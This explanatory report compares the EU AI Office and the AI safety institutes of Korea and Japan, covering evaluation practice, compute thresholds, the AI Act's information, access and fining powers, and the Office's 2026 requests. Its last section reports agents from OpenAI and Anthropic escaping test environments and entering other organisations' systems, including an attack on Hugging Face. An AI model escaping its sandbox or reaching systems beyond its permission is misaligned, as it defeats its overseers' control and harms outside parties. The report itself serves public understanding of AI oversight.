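# AI testing bodies under binding law: the EU AI Office and the institutes of Korea and Japan

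## What is a government AI testing body, and what can a statute add to it?

A government AI testing body is a public organisation that examines advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Many are called "AI safety institutes". Britain and the United States announced the first two in the autumn of 2023, and by the end of 2024 the European Union, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and South Korea had founded or announced similar bodies. Most have no power over the companies whose models they test, so they rely on developers to give them access voluntarily.

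Three government AI testing bodies work alongside a statute on AI: the European AI Office (part of the European Commission), the Korean AI Safety Institute ("Korea's institute") and the Japan AI Safety Institute ("Japan's institute"). The three statutes differ widely in force, so comparing the bodies may show what a law changes for the people who do the testing.

### Evaluations, and why governments run their own

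*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes evaluations as techniques and procedures that test AI systems across tasks to understand their behaviour and capabilities. A safety evaluation tests whether a system has a capability that could do serious damage, or whether the safeguards around that capability hold.

To test a model's hacking ability, for example, testers build a copy of a small company network on isolated machines, leave a weakness in it and hide a file on the innermost server. They give the model a command line and tell it to fetch the file, then repeat the attempt fifty times, counting the successes and noting how far the model got when it failed. If the model refuses, they learn that its safeguards held that day, but very little about what it could do for someone who got round them. So they also want a version without safeguards,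 which only the developer can supply. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or the testers may have given it poor tools and too little time. Much of what an evaluation can show therefore depends on access, meaning what testers can reach and when.

The British institute's early tests covered cyber-attacks, expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, long sequences of autonomous actions that people might find hard to control, and "jailbreaks", which are users' tricks for getting past safeguards.

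Developers run tests like these themselves, but they have a product to sell and choose which results to publish. The British science ministry, DSIT, gave its new institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI (*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023). A government also knows things about weapons and cyber-attacks that it will not tell a company, and Araujo and colleagues think the institutes may have benefited from sensitive information held by other agencies. Non-profit evaluators had been working since late 2022 or early 2023, but according to Araujo and colleagues, these groups could not keep up with the industry on their own.

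### Founded by executive decision, with access by agreement

Governments set up the first institutes without legislation. The British prime minister announced the UK's institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter from Donelan, the responsible minister, to a House of Lords committee. It grew out of a government taskforce and opened a few days later at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The American institute began under an executive order of President Biden, as Nextgov reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024), and was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency.

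Neither institute could order a company to hand over a model, so both sought voluntary cooperation. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* records that leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed at Bletchley to collaborate on safety evaluations. In August 2024 the American institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes as a framework for access to major new models before and after public release. The testers' findings were not binding. The trade association techUK (2024) told its members that the British institute was not a regulator and that developers would still decide whether to release their systems.

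This arrangement worked better than one might expect without legal force. The British institute, which now calls itself UK AISI, still lists access to leading models before deployment among its assets. Araujo and colleagues suggest that government status likely helped in the negotiations, because a company that refused risked tougher enforcement later. They infer this without documenting any particular negotiation. If they are right, the companies always cooperated partly because of the prospect of future laws.

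They also see advantages in having no regulatory powers. The institutes stayed small and quick, avoided much of the procedure that comes with coercive authority, and stayed out of some political fights. Giving testers legal powers would mean losing some of these advantages.

A testing body that rests on an executive order is vulnerable because a later administration can repeal the order, as the second Trump administration did with the Biden order in January 2025. The American institute survived but was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

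The three bodies that now have a statute beside them began in the same way:

- The AI Office dates from the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on 21 February 2024. Its host is the Commission's own department for digital policy, the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology.
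- Japan's institute opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the economy ministry, which announced it in METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024).
- Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024, the date in The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). Its host is the state research institute ETRI, a choice the science ministry had made public beforehand, as Asia Business Daily reported in *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*.

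### Binding law and soft law

Binding law creates duties that a court or an authority can enforce. Soft law consists of guidelines, codes and pledges. A company that ignores them breaks no law, but it may damage its reputation or lose a government contract.

A recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the accord asks each company for internal controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, as were earlier pledges, including those that developers made at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026),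 a comparison of AI governance schemes, notes that such commitments lack a forum before which the companies must justify their safety decisions.

The Japanese government has long defended soft law, and Ichikawa (2025) gives several reasons in *Norms in New Technological Domains*. The Japanese public worries less than Western publics about future superhuman AI, the legal system makes precautionary rules hard to enact, and officials fear that rigid rules would slow innovation. Most Japanese firms also routinely follow government guidelines, so penalties matter less. Ichikawa acknowledges that guidelines often fail to reach small firms and that malicious actors will not follow them. His argument leaves open whether foreign developers with no stake in Japanese government-industry relations will comply as Japanese firms do.

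A statute can still be soft law if it mentions developers but gives nobody the power to make them do anything. Ichikawa classes Japan's AI act of 2025 as a "basic law" that adds no new regulations or penalties. The act sets directions for government policy and states that businesses should cooperate.

### Why these laws count computation

A law that imposes binding duties must define which AI systems they cover, since no legislature wants to require bioweapons tests for simple software. The EU and Korean laws do this partly by training compute, the total number of operations that computers perform to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.

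*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. A developer would need about 53,000 of these chips to reach 10^25 FLOP in a week, or 5,300 to reach it in ten weeks, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. This requires too much hardware for a university department to reach that threshold by accident.

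Heim and Koessler support using training compute as a measure because it roughly tracks risk and is easy to work with. More training compute tends to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. A developer can easily calculate the figure and estimate it before training begins, and outsiders such as the data centre's owner can check it. Measured capability would be a better guide to danger, but measuring it requires an evaluation, and somebody has to decide which models to evaluate. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute as a first filter, with evaluations to determine which precautions a model needs.

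A compute threshold is still a crude filter. A model's size does not reliably indicate whether it is harmful, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. Improvements after the main training run can add as much capability as five to twenty times more compute. Heim and Koessler would nevertheless count only the main run, arguing that later fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total. That figure is now too low, because developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning after the main run. The EU's approach, which counts all computation that enhances a model before deployment, looks sounder now than it did in 2024.

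The EU and Korea use their thresholds differently. The EU AI Act's threshold applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and go into many different products. The Act presumes that such a model carries systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider then has extra duties unless it can rebut the presumption. Korea's threshold is ten times higher and is one of three conditions that must all hold. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026, ZDNet Korea) lists them: at least 10^26 operations in training, use of the most advanced AI technology, and a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights.

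Training compute at the frontier has grown about fourfold a year, so a tenfold difference between thresholds is about twenty months of progress. It also changes how many models are in scope. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. No existing institute could examine 300 models carefully. A moving threshold, set at one tenth of the compute of the largest model at the time, would cover only about 15 models a year.

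### Six things a statute can do

Legislators who give an AI testing body a legal mandate have at least six decisions to make, and they can make each without the others.

1. They can name the body. A minister can close what a minister opened, whereas a body that a statute requires lasts until the legislature changes its mind. Naming it does not bring its staff any closer to a model.

2. They can set its tasks, and the verbs matter. When Japan's institute opened, METI gave it the provisional job of examining evaluation methods and standards, which is different from evaluating a developer's model. The European Commission charged the AI Office with conducting evaluations and investigating possible infringements.

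3. They can put duties on developers, for instance to assess risks, reduce them and report accidents. These duties can apply even if no public tester ever touches the model.

4. They can give the state a right to information or to the model itself. These are separate rights. A company can answer every written question about a model and still keep testers away from it. The EU Act provides for both, with a formal request for information for the first.

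5. They can punish refusal. A right without a penalty is close to a polite request. The penalty may fall on unsafe conduct directly, or only on a company that ignores an official request or order. The second kind is an indirect penalty: the company pays for its silence, whatever the state of its model.

6. They can protect the body from those who fund or direct it, with a budget of its own, a fixed term for its director, a right to publish, or a ban on outside instructions. The founding decision of the AI Office did little of this. It placed the Office under its directorate's annual management plan, staffed it largely by redeployment, and asked it to support the roll-out of AI as well as to help police it.

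A statute can give powers to an office other than the one that does the testing, so even under a strong law the testers may have to wait for that office to act. In Korea, 김 reports, developers submit the results of their safety measures to the science minister. In the EU, the AI Office investigates and helps prepare decisions, but the Commission makes them. Japan's act provides for investigation, guidance and advice by the government, while the Japan AI Safety Institute works from the "policies and directives" of the Cabinet Office and ministries, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025).

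### When the three laws arrived

In all three jurisdictions, the testing body came before the statute. Araujo and colleagues place the AI Office after the enactment of the EU AI Act, but the European Commission wrote in the Office's founding decision that the decision should take effect before the Act was adopted. On the day Korea's institute opened, its director, Kim Myung-joo, told reporters he still hoped the National Assembly would pass the AI Basic Act (Asia Business Daily, *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*). The Cabinet Office, Government of Japan, gives the effective dates for Japan's act in *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*.

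| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 January 2024 | The Commission decides to establish the AI Office |
| 14 February 2024 | Japan's institute opens |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| 27 November 2024 | Korea's institute opens |
| 26 December 2024 | Korea's National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act |
| 28 May 2025 | Japan's parliament passes its AI act, which takes partial effect on 4 June |
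| 2 August 2025 | EU duties on providers of general-purpose AI models start to apply |
| 1 September 2025 | Japan's act takes full effect |
| 22 January 2026 | Korea's act takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose AI models start to apply |

The EU deliberately left a year between the two August dates. During that year, providers of general-purpose AI models already had legal duties in the EU, but the Commission could not yet fine them for a breach.

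## What can the EU AI Office demand from a model developer?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to compel developers of general-purpose AI models to hand over documents, provide access to a model for testing, and change or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine developers who refuse.

The Office does most of this work using powers that belong to the Commission. The Act's definition, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c*, makes the Office a function of the Commission, so every mention of the Office legally means the Commission. Under Article 64, the Commission develops its expertise in AI through the Office. Article 88, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, gives the Commission exclusive powers over the chapter on general-purpose AI models and requires it to entrust the work to the Office. A national regulator that suspects a model developer of breaking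 these rules can ask the Commission to act but cannot open its own case.

### The duties that the Office checks

The Act places its duties on a model's "provider", normally the company that developed it and offers it under its own name. Article 2 covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

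Under Article 53, every provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested its model, and must give this documentation to the Office on request. It must also supply documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU (Article 54). Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties, unless their model poses systemic risk.

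Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay and protect the model and the machines that hold it against intruders.

Under Article 51, models above 10^25 FLOP are presumed to belong to this class, and the Commission can add others. The Commission's questions and answers on the Act list a model's measured capabilities, number of users and access to tools among the grounds for adding it. The Commission can also change the threshold by a delegated act, a rule that it makes under authority from the legislature. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that its model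 does not belong in the class, but the Commission can reject that argument.

These duties are broad. The duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, for example, does not specify how many tests to run or when to stop a release. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Article 56 provides for, supplies this detail. Independent experts drafted it with the Office's support, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs that chapter commits to writing a framework that states how much risk it will accept and what it will do as risks grow. It also commits to writing a report on each model, with its test results and the reasons for going ahead, and to sending both documents to the Office. In most cases, it must also bring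 in outside evaluators.

Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider can use the Code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act, and one that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If he describes the Office's view correctly, the Office is judging even companies that rejected the Code by the Code's standards, although they are legally required to comply only with the Act itself. Most of the large Western developers signed in the summer of 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

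Signing the Code does not protect a company from enforcement. The Office monitors whether signatories keep their commitments, and the Commission must take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. But the Commission cannot fine a company merely for breaking the Code, because Article 101 requires a breach of the Act or of a demand made under it.

### Monitoring, complaints and alerts

Article 89 allows the Office to take the steps it needs to monitor providers. The Office can do much of this without using legal force. Like any customer, it can read a developer's published safety reports and buy access to the public version of a model to test it.

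Article 89 also gives "downstream providers", the companies that build a general-purpose model into their own products, a right to complain. For example, a firm that sells medical software could complain that the developer of the underlying model withheld documentation it needs. The complaint must set out the facts and name the provisions at issue. According to lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal news service, a well-supported complaint can serve as the factual basis for a formal inquiry. Ordinary users and academic researchers don't have this right, but they can still send the Office what they find.

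The scientific panel, a group of outside experts whom the Commission selects for their knowledge and their independence from AI companies, can also warn the Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel's procedural rules, published on EUR-Lex, require at least a simple majority for an alert because of the possible consequences for the provider. The panel submits its evidence through a secure interface.

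After an alert, the Commission may do nothing, or it may use any of its powers over the model once it has informed the European AI Board, on which each member state has a representative. The panel itself has no power over a company, but it can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

### Requests for information, and which ones bind

The first formal power is the request for information. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider for the documentation it has to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission must give its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

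EU enforcement law often distinguishes a "simple request" from a request by decision. The recipient must answer a request by decision. It need not answer a simple request, but it can be fined if it answers falsely. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, added this distinction to the AI Act, but only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, and not for the models inside them. Article 75a of the amended Act (Omnibus text on EUR-Lex) requires the Office to tell the recipient of a simple request that it has no obligation to reply.

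Under Article 91, which governs models, a request for information binds the provider whether or not the Commission has adopted a formal decision, because the provider "shall supply the information requested" and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. Lawyers writing on Mondaq read it the same way.

In August 2026, the Office sent its first requests to model providers under the title "Simple request for information", Mätzler reports. The title makes the duty to answer less clear, because a company could argue that the term means a voluntary request elsewhere in the Act and that it should face no penalty for not answering. The argument looks weak, since a title cannot remove a duty that the Act imposes, but only the EU courts could settle it, so a cautious company will answer.

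### When the Office may test a model

Written answers depend on what the developer tested and chose to record, so the Act also allows the Office to examine the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* permits an evaluation on either of two grounds, and the Office must consult the Board before using one:

- The Office wants to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, and the information it gathered through requests is insufficient.
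- The Office wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model that belongs to the systemic-risk class, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel.

The first ground for testing applies to any general-purpose AI model, but only after requests for information have not produced enough information. The second has no such condition, and the words "in particular" mean that the Office can act without an alert. The Office could therefore, in principle, begin with a test when it investigates the most powerful models. EU law's general requirement of proportionality would still favour asking questions first, and a company would surely raise this in court if the Commission did not.

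Article 92 allows the Commission to request access to a model through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The powers had taken effect on 2 August.

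Under the implementing regulation, the Commission requests access by decision and specifies in it the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. It can set a minimum speed and capacity, which matters because testers often need thousands of attempts. The access can extend to:

- source code and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
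- the system's internal state, which testers may inspect and modify while they interact with the model;
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

The provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do.

On paper, the Commission's access is broad. If a developer's staff use a version of the model without safeguards, the Commission can apparently demand it too, though the regulation does not make clear whether a developer that has no such version would have to build one. Inspecting the model's internal state may also cover the reasoning it writes before it answers, which companies often hide from customers. Demands for the model's weights are also likely to be disputed. Article 92 does not mention weights, and an implementing act can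 only fill in the details of the law it implements, so a company could claim that the Commission has exceeded its powers. The Office might avoid that dispute in most cases by testing on the developer's own machines, and then it would not have to protect a copy of the weights, which are very valuable.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the work, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list, through procurement or directly from the scientific panel. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous twelve months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. That flexibility may be necessary, because people who can test frontier models often learned how by working with the companies that make them. The provider can object to an expert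 in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if serious doubts arise.

### Orders, fines and the right to be heard

Once the Commission has found a problem, Article 93 lets it require a provider to fulfil its duties under Articles 53 and 54, such as completing its documentation. The Commission can also require measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before any of this, the Office may open a structured dialogue, in which the provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and take no further action.

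The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider can be fined for ignoring one. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The percentage sets the maximum when turnover exceeds €500 million, as it does for the largest developers. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

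The Commission can fine a model provider for breaching its duties, ignoring a request for information, answering one falsely or incompletely, refusing access for an evaluation, or disobeying a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine for obstructing the Commission is the same as for neglecting a serious risk.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that EU product law gives to manufacturers. The Commission must state the grounds for a measure and explain how to challenge it. It must normally hear the provider first, with at least ten working days to respond, but in urgent cases the hearing can come afterwards. *Article 101* also requires the Commission to send the provider its preliminary findings before deciding on a fine, and lets the Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

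The implementing regulation lets the Commission act much faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks convincing at first sight.

### Models that are not yet on the market

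Under the AI Act, the Office can learn about a model before its launch, but it cannot insist on testing it first. When the Office's powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the text of the Act does not support this.

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any research, testing and development activity on a model before the provider places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 92 covers only general-purpose AI models, so it does not cover an unreleased prototype. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the Act applies to a model once it goes on the market after such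 work (quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models*, 2024).

"The market" here means the EU market. If a company released a model in the United States three months before releasing it in the EU, the Office would have no right to test it during those three months, even if millions of people in the United States were using it.

Several other provisions do apply earlier, and they may explain the press reports. The clearest is the duty to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. Developers plan their computation long in advance, so a company will usually know this before training ends. The Commission learns from the notification that a model is coming and roughly how large it is, but does not get access to the model.

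Signatories to the Code give the Office more information. A signatory confirms its safety framework at least two weeks before it releases a model with systemic risk, and it gives the Office its report on the model by the time of the release. The Office may accept an interim report if the full one needs up to fifteen more working days. The company does not need the Office's approval to release the model, and it does not have to wait after submitting the report.

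Providers must also run their own tests before release. Under Recital 114, they are expected to evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". After release, the Commission can demand the records of those tests and punish a company that skipped them, which gives developers a reason to test early even when no official is present.

The Commission might be able to reach an unreleased model in two ways, though both are uncertain. The first is its power to order interim measures, since keeping a model off the market could mean blocking a launch as well as ending sales. But the Commission would first need a prima facie finding of infringement, and providers have few duties they could breach before launch. The most obvious breach would be a failure to notify.

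The second possibility concerns models that companies use internally. Recital 97 exempts a provider's own model from the duties if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Other internal uses might therefore count as placing the model on the market. A developer that relies on an unreleased model to run a service for its customers might already fall under the Act. The company would have strong reasons to contest that reading, and the Commission would have a weak basis for a large fine because the recital is part of the Act's preamble.

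### Models from before August 2025

Article 111 of the Act gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. This postpones the providers' deadline without changing the Office's powers over those models, although PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* describes it as a later start for the powers themselves. The practical effect is similar, because the Commission can hardly punish a company for missing a deadline that has not passed.

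The delay matters because developers often keep training an existing model and sell the result under a new name. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines for model providers treat everything a provider does to a model after its large initial training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company might therefore argue that a 2026 product built on a training run from early 2025 is an old model and has until August 2027 to comply. That argument would be harder to defend if the product were much more capable than its predecessor.

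### What the Omnibus added for AI systems

The Digital Omnibus left the Commission's powers over models unchanged and gave the Office stronger powers over some AI systems. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Office alone supervises an AI system if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model in it. The typical case is a chatbot that a developer runs on its own model. The Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines regulated under the EU's Digital Services Act. National authorities still supervise systems in certain sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, policing, border control and the courts.

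Under the Omnibus text on EUR-Lex, AI Office officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must assist, with the police if necessary. The Office can also impose periodic penalties, which grow each day until the company complies. These powers go well beyond what the Commission can do about a model. They became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

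| | General-purpose AI models | AI systems under the Office |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The provider must answer | The operator must answer only if the request is a decision |
| Access | The Commission requests it by decision, for an evaluation | The Office can order access and explanations |
| Inspection of premises | No such power | Yes, with a court's permission where national law requires it |
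| Periodic penalties | None | Up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day |
| Official tests before release | None | Only for some high-risk systems |

The implementing regulation for models mentions periodic penalties in its rules on time limits. This looks like a drafting error, because Article 101 of the AI Act provides only for fines, and an implementing act cannot create a penalty that the Act lacks.

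The last row of the table shows the closest the Act comes to official testing before release. The Omnibus makes the Office responsible for checking high-risk systems under its supervision that need an outside assessment before they go on sale. The Commission must delegate these checks to certified private or public testing organisations, and the developer pays for them. Few systems will qualify, because most high-risk systems need only an internal check by their developer. The main exception concerns biometric identification. The high-risk rules do not start until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

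The Omnibus also added a provision to Article 64 that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources" for enforcement, subject to the normal budget procedure. It sets no figure for staff or funds.

### An example: a developer that gives thin answers

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it in the EU in the autumn of 2026. The company has not signed the Code. The Office asks how it tested whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company replies with a short table of scores, but does not explain how many attempts the testers made, which tools the model had, or whether its safeguards were on.

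The Office would probably begin by talking to the company. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office has relied mainly on technical dialogues so far, and that the Commission expects to use its formal powers when voluntary compliance fails. If the talks led nowhere, a second request stating exactly what was missing from the first answer would be sensible. The company could then no longer plead a misunderstanding if the case ended in a fine. The Commission could already try to fine the company for an incomplete answer, but the Office would learn nothing more about the model that way.

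Before testing the model, the Office would consult the Board. It could rely on both grounds in Article 92, since the developer's answers were insufficient and the model is in the systemic-risk class. The Commission would then adopt a decision on access. It might demand a version that does not refuse dangerous questions, the tools that the developer's own testers used, and enough capacity for several thousand attempts. It would also have good reason to require the developer to turn off logging, because a developer that saw the questions could train its next model to pass the test, and some questions might contain information about weapons that governments would not want on a company's servers.

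If the results were reassuring, the model would stay on sale, but the company would still have to correct its documentation. If they caused serious concern, the company could offer stronger safeguards in a structured dialogue, and the Commission could make the offer binding. The Commission could also order the company to adopt such safeguards or withdraw the model.

If the company instead refused to give the testers access, the Commission would open proceedings and send its preliminary findings. Under the implementing regulation, the company would have at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It could see the evidence against it, although only its outside lawyers and technical experts could read most of the confidential material. The fine could reach €300 million. The regulation's only time limit for the decision is a limitation period of five years, which restarts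 with each formal step but normally runs out after ten years in total.

Fining a company for refusing access would not give the Commission access to the model. The Commission can also order measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation, which the refusal would prevent. It could still restrict or withdraw the model, but that would mean taking its harshest step without having measured the model's dangers, and the company would make this its main argument in court.

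The Office might be able to get around the limits on its powers over models by investigating the company's own chatbot. Because the chatbot runs on the company's own model, the Office supervises it as an AI system. In a case about the chatbot, it can inspect the company's EU offices or impose daily penalties. Under Article 75a, the Office may use what it finds only for the purposes of the AI Act, which include enforcing the rules on models. However, it must tell the company the subject and purpose of each inspection, and a judge might reject an inspection of a chatbot that is really a search for evidence about the model.

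## What has the AI Office done since its powers took effect in August 2026?

By early December 2026, the AI Office had used its new powers to send two rounds of requests for information, one to about thirty companies in August and one to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. The Commission's reports on this work mention no model tests under Article 92, formal proceedings or fines.

The powers took effect just after two serious failures in companies' own tests of agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves. In July, an OpenAI agent got out of its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agent reached the internet through an unknown flaw in software that supplied code packages to the test environment, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, and Hugging Face later reconstructed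 about 17,600 of the agent's actions. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' live systems. A configuration error had left those test environments connected to the internet.

### The August requests

Lawyers disagree on whether the Commission sent the first requests on 24 August (Mätzler) or 29 August (the lawyers on Mondaq). The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that they had been sent that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. She published it on the weekend of 29 August, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quoted it.

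The requests covered two subjects. One set of questions, on safety and security, went to developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know:

- how developers protect their models and the buildings that house them, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
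- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the Office sent these questions with guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. She has said the AI Act requires the use of outside experts for very capable models. That goes further than the Act, since the commitment to outside evaluators comes from the voluntary Code of Practice. A company that has not signed the Code could therefore dispute her reading, but it would still have to answer the questions.

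The other set, on copyright and training data, went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered the Office's informal questions about copyright. The Office asked them to explain how they comply with EU copyright law and to provide the summary. Authors and publishers need the summaries to find out whether a developer trained a model on their work.

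Reports differ on how many companies received each set. Euractiv and Mondaq say that more than thirty received the copyright questions. Virkkunen told TVN24 that about ten companies received the safety questions and about twenty the copyright questions. Boursorama reports that the Commission said on 1 September it had written to more than thirty companies in all, which roughly fits the sum of Virkkunen's figures. Mätzler describes the safety questions as additional ones for providers of models with systemic risk. If those companies also received the copyright questions, the counts agree, with about thirty companies receiving copyright questions and about ten of them also receiving safety questions.

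The Commission has not published a list of recipients. When Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, none replied immediately. On 9 October, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen confirmed both names to TVN24 and said that Chinese companies had also received questions, without naming them.

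OpenAI and Anthropic may have received their requests later than the other developers. In August, Virkkunen said the Office had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them. In mid-September the Commission had not yet said whether either company had received a formal request, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). A month later, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both. According to a summary of the Euronews account in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and then sent formal requests. Constantin notes that her outlet had not verified this. If the account is accurate, the Office first relied on voluntary cooperation,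 as the institutes without legal powers do, and used its legal powers when that produced too little.

### What the requests do not show

A request for information is not a finding that a company has broken the law. The Office appears to have chosen the recipients of the safety questions because their models were advanced, so readers can infer little about those companies' conduct from the questions. The copyright questions point more directly to a possible breach, since anyone can see that a company has not published its summary. The Commission would still have to establish that the company had a duty to publish one and had missed its deadline, which is not until August 2027 for older models.

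Some companies that received no request may only have been answering the Office's informal questions, so the lack of a request does not show that they had satisfied the Office.

The replies are also limited as evidence. A developer can describe its test environment as secure in good faith and be wrong, as OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered this summer. The Office can compare ten companies' answers and see which are vague, but it cannot tell from them whether a model would break out of its test environment.

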